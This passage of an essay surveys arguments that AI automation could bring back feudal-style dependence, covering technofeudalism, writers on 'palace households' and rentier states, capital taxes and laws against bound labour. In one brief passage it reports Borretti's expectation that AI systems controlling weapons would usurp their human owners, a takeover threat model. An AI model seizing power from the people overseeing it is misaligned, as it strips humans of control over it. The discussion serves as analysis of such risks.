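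Kotkin's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He points out that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. Such comparisons usually set a company's market value, which reflects all its expected future profits, against a country's output in a single year, so they make companies look larger than they are. He also quotes Jim Wunderman, a former head of the Bay Area Council, who says that chief executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". If he is right, these barons still depend on human labour. Automation might change that, since an executive whose company could use AI to do its work would have few employees to fear.

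The Runnymede comparison concerns magnates and a king, so it belongs to feudalism in the narrow sense. Kotkin wrote more about ordinary people in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020). He describes a society hardening into estates, in which small property owners decline and a class of "new serfs" grows. These serfs have no property and little chance of acquiring any, but they owe no one labour.

### The claim that feudalism has already returned

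Other writers think a kind of feudalism is already here. Their thesis, called technofeudalism, is that large digital platforms have replaced markets with private domains and profit with rent. Its best-known advocate is Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, who set it out in *Technofeudalism* (2023).

Varoufakis bases his argument on the difference between profit and rent. A firm earns profit by making something better or more cheaply than its rivals, and loses it when they catch up. An owner earns rent by controlling something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a plot in a town centre. Varoufakis thinks that Amazon's shop and Apple's App Store are now like that plot. The owner's software determines what each shopper sees and adjusts to the shopper's choices. Sellers must pay the owner to reach those shoppers, and Varoufakis calls this payment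 "cloud rent". For example, if a developer sells a $10 subscription through the App Store at the standard 30 per cent commission, Apple takes $3, although it did not make the product.

Varoufakis calls sellers "vassal capitalists". Warehouse staff and drivers who work at a pace set by an algorithm are "cloud proles". Users are "cloud serfs", because nobody pays them for the reviews, videos and personal data that make the platform valuable.

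The French economist Cédric Durand had made a related case in *Technoféodalisme* (2020), with more emphasis on dependence than on fees. People find it hard to leave a service that holds their contacts and history, and he compares them with peasants attached to the soil. In his view, when users cannot easily leave, a company gains more by capturing additional people and data than by producing things more efficiently, so its investment becomes a form of predation.

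Jodi Dean, an American political theorist, argues in *Capital's Grave* (2025) and earlier essays that capitalism is turning into what she calls neofeudalism. She sees private powers taking over state functions, a division into new lords and peasants, rich cities surrounded by neglected hinterlands, and a general sense of insecurity and approaching catastrophe. She pays more attention to work than Varoufakis or Durand do, because so many people now earn their living by serving others, for instance as drivers, cleaners or carers. Her account therefore comes closest to describing feudal labour. But these workers sell their services for money, often to strangers, and their customers do not owe them protection.

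In 2012 the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Wired* that computer users were becoming vassals who relied on companies for protection. People had once secured their own machines, for example by installing antivirus software. Now they kept their email and photographs with Google, Apple or Microsoft, or bought devices that the maker controlled, and trusted the company to keep attackers out. Schneier thought this made sense for most people, because the companies were better at security than they were. But he worried that users had no say in the arrangement and could do little if a company changed its terms, made a mistake or handed over their data. He wanted governments to impose duties on the companies, much as the growth of central states and law had once limited lords.

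### Rent, investment and competition

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, replied to these arguments in "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason", which *New Left Review* published in 2022. Varoufakis had by then sketched his thesis in articles, though his book had not yet come out. In the Marxist account from which the debate starts, a feudal lord took his peasants' surplus by force and had little reason to improve production. Morozov objects that Google and Amazon spend enormous sums on research and equipment and compete hard for each other's business. Google cannot rely on its users' data alone, because it has to build and keep improving a search engine to sell advertising. The companies do benefit from data they never paid for, but Morozov thinks capitalists have always taken whatever they could get cheaply, often with political help.

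The AI boom supports Morozov. Krugman writes that AI-related investment is now crowding out investment in almost every other sector, especially housing construction and manufacturing. Owners who could live off a captive population would have little reason to spend on that scale. But a company might also spend heavily now so that it can charge rent later. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, describes AI as a "productive rentier asset", whose returns come from controlling access and keeping it scarce. If he is right, Morozov's evidence of investment does not rule out Varoufakis's cloud rent.

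Medieval lords sometimes combined the two as well. Many English lords built a mill, required their tenants to grind their grain there, and kept part of it as a toll. Apple's commission is much more like that toll than like Hugh Miller's three days of work a week. So the platforms resemble one feature of manorial life, but it is a charge for using the lord's equipment, not a duty to work for him.

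The dispute over whether this makes the present economy feudal is mostly about what to call it. Varoufakis treats rent as the essential feature, Durand treats dependence as essential, and Morozov looks at how owners compete and invest. Elizabeth Brown's complaint about medieval historians applies to them too, since more evidence about Amazon would not settle which feature matters most.

### Platforms and the four features

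It is easier to say whether a platform creates the kind of tie that existed on a manor. The table checks the people Varoufakis and Schneier describe against the four features of a feudal-style arrangement.

| Person | Gives labour or service | Gets protection and a living | Personal tie, hard to leave | Company holds justice or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Unpaid posts and data | Security for accounts; no living | Impersonal; leaving is a nuisance | Can close the account |
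| Seller or app developer | No; pays a fee | Access to customers | Impersonal; leaving may ruin the business | Can remove the product and rule on disputes |
| Warehouse worker or driver | Yes | A wage; little protection | Impersonal; can quit | Can dismiss |

Users are a poor match for serfs, although Varoufakis calls them that. The abbot's court could punish Hugh Miller for missing a day's work. Nobody has to write a review, and a user who stops posting usually keeps the account. Users receive something like a lord's protection, as Schneier pointed out, but they give mostly money, data and attention in return. Very few get their food and housing from the company.

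Sellers are the most dependent. A shop that makes nearly all its sales through Amazon could lose its livelihood if Amazon removed it, and Amazon also rules on many disputes between the shop and its customers. This gives Amazon a kind of private jurisdiction, backed by the threat of removal. But the seller is a business that pays for access, and its position is closer to that of the Japanese landholders who gave a patron a share of their income than to that of a serf.

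Warehouse workers work for a wage. Most live in housing unconnected to their employer, so they are less tied to it than miners in company towns were. The resemblance to feudal labour would be much closer if a technology company provided its workers' homes as well as their income and security, and public support was no longer available. The company would then be doing what the last two steps of the argument about automation describe.

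For now, public authorities can also constrain the platforms, whereas a villein at Alwalton had no such recourse against the abbot. Since 2024, European Union law has required Apple to allow rival app shops on the iPhone. Apple objected but has had to comply.

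## The case that owners of machines would need no dependants

Several writers think feudalism is too hopeful a comparison, because the owners of automated capital could do without everyone else. The abbot of Peterborough, by contrast, needed Hugh Miller and the other villeins at Alwalton to work his own land there, even though he could fine them in his court. The Johannesburg Review of Books gave an early version of the idea that workers would be unnecessary in its review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015), describing a techno-feudal world where robots are the workforce and the peasants are "entirely superfluous". These writers mostly predict that owners would exclude people rather than protect them in return for service, because owners would have no use for the service.

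### Ten thousand owners

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. The post argues that self-interest also explains why most people have prospered under capitalism. A machine may multiply a worker's output a thousandfold, but it produces nothing without the worker, so its owner needs him. The owner also needs customers, and workers with enough schooling to run complicated equipment. Workers used that need, through a good deal of conflict, to win a share of the gains.

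The author then supposes that AI and robots can do anything a person can, and that about 10,000 people own all of them. Those owners could trade their machines' products with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike would achieve nothing, because nobody would want the strikers' labour. A revolt would fail too, because robot soldiers would shoot without hesitation and would not turn against their owners out of sympathy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed taxing capital to give everyone an income, and the author replies that this means relying on the owners' benevolence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that states collect taxes by threatening force, whether or not companies feel generous.

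In reply, the author argued that states and companies behave tolerably because everyone needs everyone else. If that need disappeared, the institutions might last for a while out of inertia, until powerful people noticed what they could get away with. The author thinks feudalism ended similarly, when industry and firearms made it obsolete.

If the 10,000 owners in the story simply withdrew, the other eight billion people could still trade with each other, and few would be poorer than they are today. The outsiders would be ruined only if the owners also held, or seized, most of the land, energy and minerals. That is a stronger assumption than owning the machines, although owners with robot armies might easily take these resources by force.

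The author suggests several ways out but finds none fully satisfying. One is a new form of strike. Each citizen would hold part of a cryptographic key that the machines needed before they could obey any order, so large numbers of people acting together could halt the country but no single person could. The author doubts this could work in more than one country.

### Palace households

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes the withdrawal of the rich in more detail, starting with why feudal lords depended on other people. Lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food or run their estates, so they needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith as well as peasants. These people tied the lord to a community and to customary obligations.

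Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and spends the profit on food, clothing, cooks and gardeners. The state taxes the profit, the wages and the purchases. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which keep house for it and farm its land. It no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so those taxes raise nothing. The family also stops meeting people outside its own class, and Carvalho expects its sympathy for them to fade. He calls such establishments "palace households".

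The rich would then have little reason to pay for other people's schools or pensions. Carvalho, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely to prevent riots and strikes. He thinks AI would also weaken that threat. Some evidence supports him, as Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. At the end of Carvalho's sequence, the elite leaves most people for dead, or worse, and "the brutal feudal hierarchy might end up looking humane".

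Carvalho presents this as a tail risk rather than a forecast, and much of his essay is about how to prevent it. His account of the chip industry gives a reason to doubt that a household could be self-sufficient. One Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and one Dutch company makes the equipment that prints them. A family whose robots needed such chips would have to buy them from somebody. Carvalho allows for this in a footnote, where he imagines the rich trading critical resources only among themselves. This is similar to the LessWrong post's scenario of 10,000 owners.

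He also says this breakdown could happen even if no company monopolised AI. But if capable robots were cheap, an ordinary family with a few acres could live without the market too. Everyone else's position would then depend mainly on who owned the land, as it did at Alwalton.

### Governments that live on machines

If the rich withdrew, people could still rely on the state, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments would neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer needed. Governments also rely on people to staff offices and, for the most part, to obey the law without being forced, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks losing the soldiers. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than elections.

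In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this dependence ends without anyone plotting to end it. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, because rival states are adopting it, and because it does not take bribes or build a following of its own. At first, crime might fall and services might improve. People would go on voting, but their votes would have less and less effect as ministers relied on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. In the extreme version, the state comes to treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

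Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would not solve this problem, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and could make it worse. Citizens who once financed the government would depend on its payments, so they would lose influence over it while it gained power over them. Such a government would resemble a lord because it would provide a living, have a monopoly on force and be hard to leave, but it would require no work and the tie would not be personal.

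### Three oil states

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare a future economy run by AI to rentier states, such as those that live on oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, since a government needs only enough workers to extract the oil and get it to port, and can do that without good schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the same reason for governments and companies everywhere, and suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A rise in that share towards the level of an oil state would be a warning.

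Their own figures show that the share of state revenue that comes from natural resources predicts little by itself about how well people live. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. The Congo's government has far less money per person to start with, but the two countries still differ greatly. Nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day, while Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

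Norway had democracy, an honest civil service and working courts before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. Drago and Laine, who cite the study, take it as a warning, since few countries are governed as well as Norway. The finding also gives some reason for hope, because several of the countries that would gain most from AI are already democracies.

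Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better test of what rulers do when voters cannot remove them. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare what became of the money. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's circle kept most of the income, and the state hardly exists outside the security services.

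Some writers who use the comparison overlook this difference. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality figures are hard to reconcile with that description.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that an autocrat with oil would rather keep the money, but shares it if he thinks people might otherwise overthrow him. This fits most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman. When Omanis protested in early 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment to people looking for work. Across the Gulf, governments employ a large share of their citizens, while foreigners do much of the work in private firms.

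The Gulf bargain therefore has some features of lordship. The ruler controls the courts and the army, and he gives his people a living and protection in return for allegiance, or at least quiet. Many citizens do work for the state, but a ruler who creates 50,000 posts in answer to a protest mainly wants to prevent unrest, whereas Hugh Miller's abbot wanted the ploughing done.

This gives owners of machines a possible reason to support people whose labour they do not need, but only while those people are dangerous. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the danger, since surveillance would reveal a revolt early and drones could defeat it. They also think that a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repressing them. The Gulf evidence so far is against them on this, because Oman's bargain outlived the sultan who made it. But it is little help in judging whether AI would remove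 the danger of revolt, because Gulf rulers have always needed soldiers. Even President Obiang has to keep his guards content.

Oil is an imperfect guide to AI in other ways. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has a reason to educate his people for a time without it. Drago and Laine point out that AI would not give him that reason. But an oil field keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, while an AI model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one. Owners who must keep outspending their competitors are less secure than an oil-rich ruler, but this would help ordinary people only if the owners were competing for their work, custom or votes.

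### Rentism and exterminism

Peter Frase, an editor of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, thinks the treatment of people whom nobody needs would depend partly on whether resources were scarce. In *Four Futures* (2016) he assumes that machines do most work, and asks whether resources are abundant and whether a small class remains dominant. Two of the four combinations are equal societies, which he calls communism and socialism, and the other two have an elite.

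"Rentism" combines a ruling class with plenty. Frase first sketched it in *Anti-Star Trek* (2010). In the television series, machines can make almost any object, and nobody needs money. Frase imagines the same abundance under strict intellectual property laws, so people must pay whoever owns each design. But most people have lost their jobs to machines and cannot pay. Szetela notes in a review of Frase's book that rentism would suffer repeated economic crises unless something like a basic income gave people money to spend. These owners would still need other people as customers, unlike the 10,000 owners who trade among themselves.

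Frase also gives a reason why some human work might survive in this future. According to the New Statesman's review, he thinks that for many powerful people, power over others is "its own reward". The argument for new lords depends on such a motive, though Frase is better known for predicting the opposite.

Peter Frase uses "exterminism" to describe a future in which a ruling class faces scarcity, because climate change and other environmental damage have left too little for everyone. The rich live in protected enclaves supplied by machines, and the poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience". Scarcity would make dependants more expensive, because a very rich owner could support a thousand people at little cost only while food, land and energy remained cheap. If owners wanted the same land and energy for themselves or their machines, even neighbours who asked for nothing would be in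 the way.

Frase did not mean exterminism as a prediction. In *The Comforts of Dystopia* (2014) he complained that readers remembered it and forgot his hopeful futures, and he gave Noah Smith's essay on drones as an example of the same gloom. He thinks some intellectuals find it reassuring to believe a better world is impossible, because then they need not work for one. In his view, the outcome depends on political struggle. But his book also describes an elite that escapes its dependence on workers. That dependence has been workers' main source of power in such struggles, so people would probably have to win before automation was complete.

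### Owners who lose control

Fernando Borretti (2026), in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, argues that people could lose the leverage that strikes give them even if everyone kept a job. He accepts that displaced workers may find new work as therapists, personal chefs, fitness instructors or craft brewers, because customers want a human being. But he says a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not stop anything vital, whereas a strike by lorry drivers can halt an economy.

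He puts this as a rough formula. A group has a say in how its state is run if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold essential work:

Power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

Borretti thinks medieval peasants could not coordinate, even though they grew all the food, because they were poor, scattered and mostly illiterate. Industrial workers did essential work and could coordinate to withhold it. After automation, people could talk to each other constantly but would have no essential work to withhold, and AI surveillance might also take away their ability to coordinate.

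The formula is too simple, as Borretti partly admits. English rebels coordinated well enough in 1381 to enter London, though the revolt failed. He also acknowledges that rich countries did not become less democratic as most of their workers moved into services. He answers that a few essential workers protect everyone else. In France, services are about 80 per cent of the economy, but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove. Democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last essential workers.

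Borretti also doubts that the people at the top would stay there. Power would pass to the few who command the AI systems that control the weapons, "and probably not for long", because he expects their AIs to usurp them sooner or later. He does not argue for this at length, but if he is right, no human lord would remain to protect anyone or receive their service. The LessWrong author avoids this outcome by assuming that AI stops at about human ability, good enough to replace workers but not to outwit its owners. Without such an assumption, the case that owners would need no dependants requires machines capable enough to make everyone else unnecessary that still obey their owners.

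Borretti lists several reasons why none of this might happen. He thinks the most likely is that institutions hold, because influential people, including older voters who no longer work, would rather keep the present system going than risk chaos.

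## The case that states, taxes and law would prevent it

Several writers have described how institutions could survive even if owners no longer needed most people's work. People without wages could still vote for governments that tax the owners of machines and pay everyone an income, and the law would still let them leave any employer. People who have food, a home and the right to leave have little reason to become anyone's dependants, however low wages fall.

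### Owners need the state too

Paul Christiano objected to *The benevolence of the butcher* on the grounds that states collect taxes by force, as part of a longer argument for this view. He agrees with the post's premise that human labour will eventually be worth almost nothing, but expects states to support their citizens by owning or taxing capital.

Christiano argues that owners depend on the state too. A capitalist, he says, has little more than a title and the expectation that the police and courts will take his side. His security guards have no more reason to obey him than subjects have to obey a king. If a factory owner can keep his factory for decades because he holds the title to it, then power does not simply follow physical usefulness, and workers who lost their usefulness would not automatically lose their votes. Christiano points out that if power did follow usefulness, a workers'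 revolution would be inevitable.

He also doubts that democracy depends on wages. Workers in the United States receive about 60 per cent of national income, and he does not think a fall in that share to zero would be the main cause of a collapse of American democracy. He expects a democracy with worthless labour to be more stable than the old monarchies were, because elections settle who rules next and leave few rivals with a plausible claim. Machines that reliably follow orders would strengthen whoever holds formal authority, and a government has formal authority over both the army and the tax office.

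Christiano concedes that present taxes on capital gains are inefficient and would raise little, and that governments will probably not reform them until they have to. He also accepts that the threat of revolt now restrains rulers, so formal checks would have to become stronger as that threat faded. He thinks American democracy is reasonably likely to collapse at some point, though not for this reason.

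According to the post, inertia would preserve institutions only for a while, and they might decay without a coup. A company whose robots grow food, for example, could pay tax, which the state would give to citizens, who would spend it on the company's food. The company would then only get its own money back. If it instead traded the food to other owners for energy and medicine, it would be better off, so it has a lasting reason to lobby against the tax. Lobbying is also safe, whereas workers who revolt risk their lives.

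Christiano was not persuaded that such incentives settle the matter. In his view, whoever is in charge tries to stay in charge, and it is hard to predict who will succeed. Pensioners offer some support for this view. They cannot strike, yet in many rich countries they have protected their public pensions by voting. But today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves, whereas owners of machines would not expect to need a basic income. The author does not say how long "a while" would be, and a few generations of inertia would matter greatly to the people living through them.

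### The permanent underclass

People who expect AI to freeze the social order often call those left without capital a "permanent underclass". Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) that even shares in an AI company would not save anyone, including billionaires.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has disputed the premises of this idea. Albrecht (2026) reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that Krier thinks labour's share of income would fall to zero only under very particular assumptions. Krier also argues that an economy run entirely by machines would still produce what people want. If people wanted an underwater theme park, machines might build it without human help, but they would still be building it for humans.

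This second point is weaker than it looks, because a market responds to people who can pay. A person with no wage and no property cannot order a theme park or a meal. Krier's argument gives a reason to think some humans would benefit from such an economy, but which ones would depend on ownership and taxation.

Krier has a stronger argument about long chains of prediction. In Zvi's *Dos Capital*, a collection of responses to the debate on AI and inequality, he warns that such forecasts depend on many factors, any of which could change the result. His warning applies to the five steps from lost wages to new lords, and to the hope that governments would tax the machines, which also requires several steps.

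### A tax on capital

Automation could weaken public finances long before it ended wages, because many countries tax wages more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a European Union in which automation makes the economy 12 per cent larger while tax rates stay the same. The budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, the model's measure of output, because income shifts towards lightly taxed capital and demand grows for state-funded health care and education. Governments could probably manage a gap of that size, but the model covers only a modest amount of automation.

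*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers the effects of full automation. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines needed workers to use them, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. Accumulating capital therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages. Robots that need no workers would end this check on the concentration of wealth.

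Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They suggest that income inequality after full automation might reach about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

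They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They expect it to be easier to justify than present taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and because voters resent inherited income more than earned income. The tax would slow growth, since growth would depend on saving, but they think it worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

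The size of the tax depends on its aim. If a government took a flat share of all income and divided it equally, the Gini coefficient would fall in proportion to the tax rate. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.42 would take a tax of about 56 per cent, with nothing left over for schools or roads. Keeping people from needing a lord would cost much less. If income averaged $80,000 a person, paying everyone $20,000 would take a quarter of all income, or an eighth if automation doubled the average. The hard part is therefore probably collecting the tax, though these sums ignore any fall in investment.

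Owners could avoid the tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so he puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the country that didn't raise its tax would have twice as much of his capital as the one that did after about eight years. At 100 per cent a year, which Trammell and Patel use as an example of very fast growth, this would take about seven months. Factories that need no skilled workers could also be built almost anywhere.

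Countries would therefore need to agree on a tax and punish those that undercut it. There are partial precedents. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, though in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Trammell and Patel fear that cooperation would get harder, because a tax haven full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Countries could tax land, which cannot move, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, too little for taxing them to limit inequality on that scale.

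Some countries would have little to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that if foreigners own a country's machines, the income from them leaves the country. An American basic income would not help a displaced clerk in Manila unless rich countries chose to share the money.

The economist Brian Albrecht's main objection is that a tax on capital would fall on workers even if every country joined in. Savers want a minimum return, say 5 per cent, to put off spending. If a government takes half the return, machines must earn 10 per cent before tax, so investors build fewer of them. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. Albrecht adds that the easy substitution of machines for workers, which drives inequality in Trammell and Patel's account, would strengthen this effect.

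His objection matters most while people still earn wages. Once wages are close to zero, workers have little to lose from lower investment and would gain from the payment. Even before then, the result depends on how the government uses the revenue. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* presents a model in which the best long-run policy for workers taxes capital more than labour and gives them the excess.

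### Shares in the machines

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman would rather people owned the machines than relied on governments to tax them. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a mid-2010s article for IZA World of Labor, he imagines a robot that can do your job for the pay you get now. If you own the robot, you keep your income and gain free time, but if someone else owns it, you lose your job and the owner collects your pay.

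Without such ownership, Freeman warns, workers will become "serfs working on behalf of the robots' overlords". He means that a few owners would dominate the economy and politics. Workers would still have jobs, because he expects machines to have less of an advantage at some work, but the jobs would pay badly. He does not describe a lord who protects the workers or a tie that stops them from leaving.

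Freeman prefers employee ownership, through shares, options or profit-sharing, to redistribution, because he thinks ageing populations and tight budgets limit what governments can do. The United States has given tax breaks to employee share plans since 1974. When he wrote, these plans covered about 11 million workers, and roughly half of American employees received some pay through shares, options or profit-sharing. He also cites evidence that firms that share ownership with employees perform better on average.

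How much people own in shares matters more than how many people own them. At a return of 5 per cent, someone would need $400,000 in shares to receive $20,000 a year, though returns might be higher in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel report that the poorer half of American households own about 1 per cent of listed shares. Employee ownership covers only employees, so it would have to spread widely before companies stopped hiring. Paolo Natali, writing in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026), wants displaced workers to own the capital that replaced them, but thinks AI removes their jobs before they can organise and demand that ownership.

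A broader version would give shares to everyone. Economists call this universal basic capital, and Growiec and colleagues consider it one of the two most promising policies, along with a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Its payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a government would have to keep raising a basic income. But if people could sell their shares, ownership would soon concentrate again. Salvian's smallholders, for example, signed their farms over to a patron when they could not pay their taxes.

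Companies would also have to give up the shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes proposals for equity taxes, under which AI firms would pay in shares, making the public a part-owner. Voluntary promises look less reliable. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was already planning a more conventional structure, according to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

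### Whether voters would choose it

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. He suggests that voters who tolerate large fortunes while capitalism drives growth might be less accepting of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. But he notes that wealth tax campaigns have kept losing despite prominent supporters.

Equal votes may not give people equal influence. Khaitan, in *Political insurance for the (relative) poor*, argues that people can convert wealth into political power in ways that are hard to see, so extreme inequality can effectively exclude poorer citizens from government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if democratic control survives, and thinks a very small tax could then keep everyone in comfort. But he doubts that voters would remain a main source of power once they had no economic or military weight.

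Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they could cause damage, as well as because they are needed. AI might, for example, let many more people make biological weapons, and societies might find a safer way for ordinary people to keep some such leverage. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that a state would then see its population as a danger and want to reduce it. He seems right about weapons, and neither Trammell nor Patel says what the safer kind of leverage would be.

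### The law against bound service

Even without an income, people today have a protection that Hugh Miller lacked. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. It binds private individuals as well as governments. In 1867 Congress also banned peonage, which means making a debtor work until the debt is paid. The law covers "voluntary or involuntary" service, so the debtor's consent does not make the arrangement legal.

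Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's contract at the end of 1907 and left after little more than a month. Alabama law treated his leaving without repaying the money as evidence of fraud. A court fined him and sentenced him to 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay the fine and costs. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1911, ruling that a state could not use its criminal law to force people to work off a debt.

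Courts also refuse to order people to perform personal service. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English judge forbade the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing for a rival theatre but would not order her to sing for the theatre she had signed with. An Indiana case from 1821 is closer to the Frankish contract of commendation. Mary Clark, a Black woman, had put her mark to an agreement to serve a man for twenty years. The state's supreme court freed her because, it held, her wish to leave showed that the service was no longer voluntary. Under the same reasoning, the hungry man in the Tours document could have left at any time, even after promising to serve for life.

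Most other countries have accepted a similar rule by joining the Forced Labour Convention of 1930, an International Labour Organization treaty with about 180 member states. It defines forced labour as work that someone demands under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered voluntarily. It exempts military service, normal civic duties, work in emergencies and some prison labour. The United States has not ratified the treaty, though its own law prohibits many of the same practices.

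These laws work only if the government is willing to enforce them. Peonage survived in the American South for decades after Bailey's case because local sheriffs and employers cooperated, and the Justice Department did not tell federal prosecutors to pursue it vigorously until December 1941. The exception for convicts left another gap. After the Civil War, southern states made vagrancy a crime and hired out convicts to private employers, so a person could be convicted for having no job and then forced to work.

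Where the law is enforced, a modern lord would have to make leaving hard without forbidding it. He could rent houses only to people who worked for him, as coal companies did. He could lend them money for medical treatment and demand it back when they left. He could also control access to something they needed, such as a safe district, a clinic or an electricity supply. Debt would be the riskiest of these methods for him, because since 2000 American law has treated using threats of serious financial harm to extract work as a form of forced labour. But a landlord can usually end a lease legally when the tenant's job ends.

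The law's protection therefore depends partly on the public income. Someone with $20,000 a year who lost a lord's house could rent another, but without that money they would have nowhere to go, even though they were legally free to leave.

### Income with conditions

A government that supports everyone could attach conditions of its own. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the US Supreme Court let New York stop a mother's welfare payments because she would not allow a caseworker into her home. In Britain, Cait Reilly, an unemployed graduate, stocked shelves unpaid in a discount shop after officials told her she could otherwise lose her benefit. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government had not made the scheme's rules properly, but rejected her claim that the scheme was forced labour. So a government may, within limits, require work in return for support, but neither it nor a private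 lord may hold a worker by force.

After full automation, a government would have little need for people to stack shelves and might ask for their loyalty instead. Venezuela has come close to this. Its government distributed bonuses through a "homeland card", and at the 2018 presidential election the ruling party set up booths near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned. Opponents called this vote-buying.

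A state that paid for everyone's living would already resemble a feudal lord in several ways. If it also demanded allegiance, the main feature missing would be a personal tie, which a ruler could create by making the payments depend on loyalty to himself.

Legal rights can limit the conditions a government places on income support. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. Shares might be safer than a benefit, because a government would have to take away property rather than just change a rule. But if a public fund held everyone's shares, officials could stop its payments too. Voters could still remove a government that abused this power, provided they could vote without fear of losing their income.

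## Why lords bound labour, and whether they would when labour is cheap

Laws and public payments could protect people from being bound to an owner of machines, but such an owner might not want to bind them. Medieval lords went to great trouble to stop peasants from leaving, and the best-known explanation is that workers were scarce. If that is right, owners should lose interest in binding people once machines make human labour plentiful and cheap. But the explanation has serious critics, and employers in some poor countries still bind workers whose labour costs very little.

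### Was serfdom a bargain?

In *The Rise and Fall of the Manorial System* (1971), the American economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that western lords and peasants both gained from serfdom, in which peasants gave labour in exchange for protection and justice. They called this a contract because neither side could change the terms alone. They thought the custom of the manor usually stopped a lord from doing so, whereas an American slave or a later serf in eastern Europe had no such safeguard.

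Their account starts in the tenth century, when land was plentiful, people were few and kings were weak. Raiders were a constant danger. A castle that protected one family also protected its neighbours, so each family had a reason to let the others pay for it. The lord's armed force let him make everyone contribute, and it also made him the obvious person to settle disputes.

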